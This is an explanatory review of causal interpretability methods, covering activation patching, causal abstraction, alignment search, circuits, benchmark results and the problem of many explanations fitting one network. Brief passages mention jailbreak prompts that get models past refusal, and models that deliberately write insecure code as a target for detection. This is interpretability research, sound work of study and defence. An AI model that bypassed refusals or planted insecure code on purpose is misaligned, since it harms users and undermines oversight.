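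Large networks may contain a lot of information that they don't use. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that an activation may carry information by coincidence, and that it is hard to distinguish between what the network has learned and what the probe has learned. Joshi and colleagues give the example that a classifier may predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, even if changing those activations would not make the model refuse.

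### Ablation

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces an activation with a constant, usually zero or the activation's average over many inputs. With the input $(1,2,3)$, setting $h_1$ to zero lowers Network A's output from 6 to 3 and leaves Network B's output at 6. Ablation therefore distinguishes the two networks, which the probe could not do.

However, setting $h_1$ to zero does not show what $h_1$ stands for. Zero is also an odd choice, because the sum of two positive numbers is never zero. In a real network, the later layers may respond to such a value in ways that never occur in normal use, and the researcher may mistake general damage for the loss of a specific function.

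Ablation can also miss a component that matters. Suppose a third network has two copies of $S$ and computes its output as the larger copy plus $c$. Removing either copy doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use $S$.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* avoids arbitrary constants by taking the replacement value from another input. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a good language model continues with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right continuation is "John". Researchers call the original sentence the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt, and proceed as follows:

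1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let all later layers respond.
4. Check how far the score has moved back toward its value on the clean prompt.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a recovery fraction,

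$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $g$ is the score difference and values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. If $g$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the component has restored $6/8$, or 75%, of the original preference.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, note that if a researcher replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right person over a stranger, which different components may perform. A component that scores zero on one pair of prompts can therefore be essential on another. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for refusal, where a successful patch shows that the intervention changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the researcher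 has found the only mechanism or that the intervention will work on new attempts to trick the model.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is closely related to *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl in which a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a network, a neuron or a larger component takes the place of the aspirin.

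Let $y(x,z)$ be the output when the input is $x$ and the component has the value $z$, and let $z(x)$ be the value that the component normally has for $x$. When the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= y(x', z(x')) - y(x, z(x)),\\
\text{direct} &= y(x', z(x)) - y(x, z(x)),\\
\text{indirect} &= y(x, z(x')) - y(x, z(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the component at the value it had on the original input. To measure the indirect effect, she keeps the original input but gives the component the value it takes on the changed input. This second procedure is also called activation patching.

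The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is $y = x + z + xz$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a component with $z(x) = x$. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3, but the direct and indirect effects are 1 each. The remaining 1 comes from the $xz$ term, which changes only when the input and component change together, so neither effect includes it.

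Vig and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They measured bias by the ratio $y = p(\text{he})/p(\text{she})$ for the next word. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers divided each effect by the original ratio because the ratios varied widely between sentences. The total effect here is therefore $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 93$. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it had for "man".

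Across 2,873 sentences of this kind, the average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same architecture with random weights, so the bias came from training. Vig and colleagues also tested *attention heads*, which carry information from one word's position to another's. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The search picked the heads that increased the effect most, and many of the other 134 reduced it. The individual effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect, so in this case the heads worked mostly independently and the interaction problem in the toy formula was small.

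### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but researchers usually also want to say what it represents. To do this with *causal abstraction*, they write down a simple causal model of how the network might solve its task, align each of its variables with some part of the network, and check whether corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define an exact match by the condition

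$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ on the network. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, and $\tau$ translates activations into values of the simple model's variables. The condition requires that a researcher who intervenes on the network and then translates the result gets the same answer as one who translates first and intervenes on the simple model.

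The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, in which the researcher runs a base input and a source input, copies one variable's value from the source run into the base run, and observes the output. For the adding networks, the hypothesis might be that they first compute $S = a+b$ and then $S + c$. Let the base input be $(1,2,3)$ and the source input $(4,5,6)$. The simple model then makes a definite prediction:

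- The base run has $S = 3$ and output $3 + 3 = 6$.
- The source run has $S = 9$ and output $9 + 6 = 15$.
- The base run with the source's $S$ should have output $9 + 3 = 12$.

In Network A, copying $h_1$ from the source run changes the output from 6 to 12, as the hypothesis predicts. In Network B the output stays at 6, so $h_1$ does not play the role of $S$ there, even though it always has the right value.

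One correct prediction is weak evidence, as this pair of inputs shows. Suppose a researcher mistakenly thinks that $h_3$ in Network B, which is $b+c$, represents $S$. Its value in the source run is $5 + 6 = 11$, and copying it into the base run gives $1 + 11 = 12$, the predicted output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to the method, uses the base input $(1,3,5)$, which exposes the mistake. If the hypothesis were true, the output would now be $9 + 5 = 14$, but copying $h_3$ still gives 12.

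Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model have the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = \text{simple model}_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of base and source pairs and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. This can differ from ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs and is right in all four cases. With two aligned variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs there are 32 possible swaps, and the network disagrees with the simple model on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%. The answers are right, but the network does not reach them through the two variables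 in the way the model describes.

Much of the work described so far fits into this framework. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. Under this theory, mediation analysis tests a simple model in which three variables form a chain from input to component to output.

### Distributed alignment search

In Network A, $S$ has a neuron to itself, which is convenient but unusual. Suppose instead that a network mixes $S$ and $c$ across two neurons:

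$$h_1 = 0.8\,S - 0.6\,c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,c, \qquad \text{output} = 0.2\,h_1 + 1.4\,h_2.$$

The output is still $S + c$. For the base input $(1,2,3)$ the neurons are $(0.6, 4.2)$, and for the source $(4,5,6)$ they are $(3.6, 10.2)$. Copying only $h_1$ changes the output to 6.6, copying only $h_2$ changes it to 14.4, and copying both gives 15. None of these swaps produces the predicted 12, so a researcher who tested only neurons would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

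The combination $0.8\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2$ equals $S$, and $-0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2$ equals $c$. These are the same two activations after a rotation of the axes. If the researcher rotates the activations, copies the first coordinate from the source, and rotates back, the activations become $(5.4, 7.8)$ and the output is 12.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. Geiger and colleagues choose a layer and the number of dimensions that a variable may occupy, start from some rotation, and swap values in the rotated coordinates. They compare each output with the simple model's prediction and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.

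They first tried this on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A person would probably solve this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results. With the best rotation, the network matched this procedure on every swap, an accuracy of 1.00, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, stayed close to 0.50, chance level for a yes-or-no answer. These accuracies come from the same data that the search used to fit its rotations, but fitting to that data did not lift the rival hypothesis much above chance.

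The second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misread. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". They found a perfect match to a model with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But when they searched inside the part of BERT aligned with the second variable, they could split it almost perfectly into a representation of each word. What looked like a representation of the relation between the words was a representation of both words, from which BERT could work out the relation later.

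The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks, which contain no procedure to find. The search did not improve accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In a large enough random layer, the search can find directions that happen to change the output in the intended way. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model. A comparison with random weights seems particularly important for models of that size.

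### Circuits and attribution graphs

In a *circuit* analysis, the researcher looks for the components that carry out a task. Unlike in the methods described so far, she may not start with a hypothesis about what those components do. A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges carry information between them. The idea goes back to a 2020 research programme that, as Barez and colleagues describe it, treated networks as understandable features connected by understandable algorithms.

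Patching each connection separately would require a run of the model for every connection. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from gradients instead. If an activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the altered one, the effect of swapping it on a score $m$ is approximately

$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A couple of runs and one gradient calculation then give an estimate for every connection. The estimate is accurate if the score changes in proportion to the activation, and can be badly wrong if it doesn't. To reduce the error, some versions average the gradient over a path between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

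The best-known circuit study of a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have used a learned association between Dallas and Austin, or first identified the state as Texas.

The researchers trained a replacement for part of the model, made of sparse features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features contributed to which others on this prompt. In the resulting *attribution graph*, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut together.

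The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting other places also worked, although some that were not American states needed a stronger intervention. This is an interchange intervention on the middle variable of a simple model, city → state → capital, and the output changed as the simple model predicts. The result is good evidence that the Texas features affect the answer in the way their label suggests, but weaker evidence about how much the answer normally depends on them, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention.

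The graph leaves out much of the model. The method takes the attention heads' attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Whatever the replacement features fail to reproduce appears as unexplained error, and the published diagram simplifies the graph further, with many features grouped by hand. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

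### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. Both use four tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the ARC collection. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, with 8 billion.

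To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from an altered prompt and measures how much of the model's preference between the two answers remains:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the answers' scores, $N$ is the whole network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model, and 0 means that it has recovered nothing. Since a larger circuit finds this easier, a method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upward. With $k$ for the share of connections kept, its two scores are

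$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The first metric gives higher scores to circuits containing components that help the model do the task, and the second measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including the model's mistakes. A method can score above 1 on the first metric if its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens when they leave out components that work against that answer. The second metric is better for someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour.

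Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on hidden test questions from an open competition. These are distances (CMD) for Llama-3.1 8B, where lower is better:

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
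| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| With gradients averaged over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| With gradients averaged over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A method would score about 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included the entire network, so random circuits are practically useless even at half the network's size. A score of 0.01 is very good. With the benchmark's circuit sizes, a method can reach it only if a circuit with a tenth of the connections reproduces the model's preference to within about a fifth. Scores are worse on the science questions, which are the closest to what people ask language models.

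Entries to the competition improved on only some of these figures. One team resampled the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Its circuits had a distance of 0.01 for Llama on the Mary and John sentences and 0.45 on the multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching had 0.09. Another method scored 0.02 on Mary and John with GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same task with Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Combining several methods did best on the first measure. For GPT-2 on Mary and John, a combination scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best attribution-patching variant.

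A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the one the model uses. To check this, Mueller and colleagues trained a network with a known circuit for the Mary and John task and measured how often a method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. The best attribution method in the competition's results scored 0.81 and plain attribution patching scored 0.73, so both made many mistakes in the only network whose circuit was known.

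In the track for variables, a method has to locate where a network represents something like the position of the right answer, and interventions there must change the output as the simple model predicts. Distributed alignment search performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. The comparison favours alignment search, which trains on examples of the variable it has to find, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without access to the task. But individual neurons have no such advantage, so merely matching them is a poor result for a method meant to improve on them. The 2026 sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues give further reason to doubt sparse autoencoders, since partly random ones could edit facts about as well as fully trained ones. In the competition, one team improved on the benchmark's results with low-dimensional and nonlinear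 projections of the activations.

### Uncertainty in the scores

Small differences between methods may be due to chance. The multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in its hidden test set. Asiaee recommends treating any score from interventions as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ after

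$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests. For 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, that is 738 tests, and for an error of 0.01 it is about 18,400. With 50 tests the guaranteed error is 0.19. The bound is cautious, and it doesn't apply directly to the benchmark's distances, which are not simple averages of this kind, but it gives an idea of how little 50 questions can settle.

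The formula also assumes that researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, they often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, or search for failures. Asiaee uses confidence intervals that remain valid in either case, and a version that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest one. On circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

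These 2026 experiments used GPT-2 Small and networks that classify handwritten digits, and the largest models in the benchmark have 8 billion parameters. The causal tests with the clearest scores and error estimates therefore cover models far smaller than those in wide use. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the subject of striking demonstrations, but on selected prompts.

Even a precise score applies only to the interventions used to compute it. Asiaee describes a simple model with many variables, each of which the researcher swaps with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$, most of the base run stays intact, while with $p = 0.5$, about half of it comes from another input. The same simple model can pass at $p = 0.1$ and fail at $p = 0.5$, so an accuracy of 95% means little unless the researcher reports which swaps she made.

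## When causal experiments leave several explanations standing

A researcher can intervene correctly on many inputs and still draw the wrong conclusion about how a network works, because several explanations may predict the same results. Redundancy is the simplest case. In an earlier example, ablating one neuron at a time missed both copies of the sum $S = a + b$.

### Copies and backups

If the copies are $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the output is $\max(h_1, h_2) + c$, the input $(1,2,3)$ gives 6. The output stays at 6 if either copy is removed and falls to 3 if both are. *Joint ablation*, the removal of several parts at once, therefore finds what single ablations miss, but testing every possible group takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples, so a researcher usually needs some reason to suspect a particular group.

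Joint ablation also doesn't show how the parts share the work. Language models can have backup parts that are normally inactive and take over when another part fails. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out, these backups can hide a component's role from a researcher who patches it. Suppose that $h_2$ is such a backup. It is zero as long as $h_1$ works, takes the value $S$ if $h_1$ is zero, and the output is $h_1 + h_2 + c$. The two networks then respond as follows:

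| Intervention | Two copies | Main neuron and backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Remove $h_1$ | 6 | 6 |
| Remove $h_2$ | 6 | 6 |
| Remove both | 3 | 3 |
| Remove $h_1$, hold $h_2$ at its original value | 6 | 3 |

Only the last intervention distinguishes the networks. Definitions of *actual causation*, which concern what caused a particular event rather than what generally causes such events, use the same idea. In one version of the definition that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl, a set of parts caused an output if changing those parts would have changed the output, possibly with some other parts held at their actual values, and if no smaller subset meets this condition. If we consider only removals, $h_1$ alone caused the output in the backup network, while the two copies together caused it in the other network. An earlier version of the definition counts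 each copy as a separate cause. No experiment can decide between the two versions, so a researcher who reports "the cause" of an output has to say which version she is using.

### Identifiability

Joshi and colleagues describe such problems with terms from causal inference. An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a question, such as the change in output from removing $h_1$ while $h_2$ keeps its original value. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished with the available tests. After single ablations, the class contains at least three hypotheses about the neurons: the network doesn't use them, they are copies, or one is a backup for the other. Removing both neurons eliminates the first hypothesis, and removing $h_1$ while holding $h_2$ fixed distinguishes the other two.

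An estimand is *identifiable* if all the hypotheses still in the class imply the same value for it. Single ablations identify whether removing $h_1$ alone changes the output, but not what role $h_1$ plays. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Repeating single ablations on a million more inputs would shrink the error bars around zero but would not rule out any of the three hypotheses.

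### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can list every possible explanation only if a network is tiny. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests would single out one of them.

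They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron whose activations on the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2 can be read as "or" if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and as "and" if it is between 1 and 2. The rest of the circuit rules out some readings, but an average of 536 consistent ones remained per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

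Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could act as their variables. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways in total. The researchers call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and most of the 159 were incompatible.

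The circuit count is easier to discount. A circuit passes if its output is right, so adding a few harmless neurons to a good circuit can produce another that passes, and the entire network passes trivially. The 159 alignments are more troubling because each passed every swap test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Statisticians describe a similar situation with whole models, using the term *Rashomon set* for the many different models that fit the same data about equally well.

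XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few cases on which rival explanations could differ. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no clear further decline beyond about four gates. Language models use the same parts for far more tasks, so fewer explanations may fit them, but the levelling-off is a reason to doubt this. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that their networks differ drastically from language models, and argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why.

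### Alignment maps without restrictions

The rotations that distributed alignment search looks for are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

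- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation vector.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the match exists because the map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation vector, so the map can assign each input coordinates that contain the right values of the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention then mixes coordinates from two inputs, usually into a combination that no real input produces. Real inputs don't constrain how the map treats such a combination, so the map can send it to an activation vector that yields the output the algorithm predicts. The match is then perfect even though the algorithm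 is in the map rather than in the network.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third can fail in some language models because the final layer may be too narrow to make every word the top choice. The theorem covers only swaps between values that real inputs produce, which are the ones researchers use.

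Proving that a non-linear map exists does not show that training would find it, so the researchers trained such maps and tested them. They again used the task of deciding whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores its variables. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all layers, which removed that evidence. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

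They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. It matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy, although such models cannot do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training. For the largest, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, whereas the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved.

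That contrast is a reason to prefer linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues find it intuitively appealing, but they admit they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear search would miss. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, which can also learn a task by themselves, and never settled how complex a probe should be.

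### Dormant pathways

Restricting the search to linear directions does not remove every false explanation. To patch a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, a researcher changes B's activations to

$$\mathbf{h}_B' = \mathbf{h}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad p_A = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A,\quad p_B = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_B.$$

Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the output in the expected way even if the network does not normally use $\mathbf{v}$. The direction has to combine two others:

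$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

Take a network that receives a number $x$ and has three neurons, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, with the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output normally equals $x$ and comes from $h_3$ alone. Let prompt A have $x = 5$ and prompt B have $x = 1$, so that the activations are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Patching the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from A into B gives $(3,2,1)$ and changes the output from 1 to 5, as if the direction carried the value of $x$. But copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from A into B gives $(5,0,1)$ and leaves the output at 1. The patch changes the output because it turns the difference in $h_1$, which doesn't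 affect the output, into a change in $h_2$, which is otherwise always 0.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models. Using alignment search on the Mary and John task, they found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names, in a layer that earlier research had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They also found dormant pathways in models' recall of facts, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. They do not reject the method. In another part of the same model, they found a direction for the names' position that further experiments on the mechanism confirmed.

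Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who created alignment search, disputed this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The rotated network from the previous section confirms the first objection. In that network, $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ equals $S$ and the output is $S + c$. Suppose one input has $S = 3$ and $c = 6$, and another has $S = 6$ and $c = 3$. Apart from scaling, the direction for $S$ is the sum of a direction for $S + c$ and a direction for $S - c$. Since $S + c$ is 9 on both inputs, its direction is dormant, and since $S - c$ has no effect on the output, its direction is disconnected. The correct explanation of this network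 therefore counts as an illusion under the formula.

The formula therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones on a single pair of inputs, but testing other pairs helps. In the rotated network, copying both neurons changes the output whenever the two inputs have different totals, while in the three-neuron network, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ never changes it. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues also defended their method by arguing that its explanations let researchers predict and control the model. The direction in the three-neuron network does give control over the output, so the difference may not matter to someone who only wants to change what the network does.

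### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which estimand they are after and which rival hypotheses their evidence leaves open. Their main example is the refusal of harmful requests, where a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway:

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports | Conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
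| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It will work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider the last kind of claim, a counterfactual, largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for simple changes to activations, since a programmer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, as in the backup network, and to know that the changed activation represents only "harmful request".

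They also warn against confusing *sufficient* with *necessary*. If patching a component makes a model refuse, the patch is sufficient for refusal, but the model may not need that component to refuse.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, researchers patch activations and then write that a component "encodes" something or that they have found "the" circuit. The figure depends on how one reads such verbs, and many researchers may use "encodes" as a convention without intending a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to the field's immature vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

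*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten well-known papers for whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would establish it, and three more did so with caveats. Only two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

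In a second audit, two coders examined 30 papers. Again, no paper had a section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 used a metric in place of an argument, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved.

These audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole, as Lin and Liu largely acknowledge. They picked the papers deliberately, and a single person coded the first ten. For the other 30, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

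The proposal does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow it from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. Under their proposal, authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that patching does not activate a dormant one. The requirement applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors could avoid it by describing the same experiment in weaker terms. Lin and Liu accept this, and the weaker description would at least be more accurate.

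Eftekharizadeh proposes a stricter test, in which every positive result has to beat a control that lacks the variable being tested. His behavioural experiment had left open whether a model uses the expert's opinion while it explains its answer, so he applied the test to that question. He fitted a direction in the activations to the option the expert had named, then intervened along it. In one model the direction tracked the option very closely, and the intervention had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But when he repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, the resulting direction produced 61% to 76% of the original direction's effect.

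None of the promising results in Eftekharizadeh's three main models passed their controls. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. He concludes only that nobody has shown the models use the expert's opinion in their explanations. They may still use it in a way his interventions could not detect.

The confidence intervals that Asiaee calls *certified interventional fidelity* guarantee a margin of error for an average score, but only for the chosen inputs and interventions. For example, one simplified version of a digit classifier agreed with the original about 99% of the time when Asiaee swapped each unit with probability 0.1, but only 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

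The guarantee also does not single out one explanation. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, a circuit of 3 attention heads and one of 13 were both certified to restore at least 95% of the model's preference. Both certificates can be correct, but they do not establish which heads make up the mechanism. Asiaee states that the method deals with estimation and leaves identification open.

### Pragmatic interpretability

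In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*, which does not require a unique true explanation. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable *proxy tasks* on which success would mean progress toward an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. For example, if the goal is to catch models that deliberately write insecure code, a proxy task could be to detect a fault that researchers have planted. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this approach separately from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms.

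The non-uniqueness results are a good argument for the pragmatic view, because if thousands of explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well, searching for the true one may be a poor use of time. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics make the same predictions in different terms. Proxy tasks also keep researchers from being misled by good scores on metrics that are not very meaningful, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

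Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and stopped working when the data changed. In their view, the training data had not determined which features would carry over to the new data.

The non-linear alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues are a good test of both positions. On the Mary and John task, the maps also worked on new sentences that followed the pattern of the training data, but they failed when the test sentences used none of the names from training.

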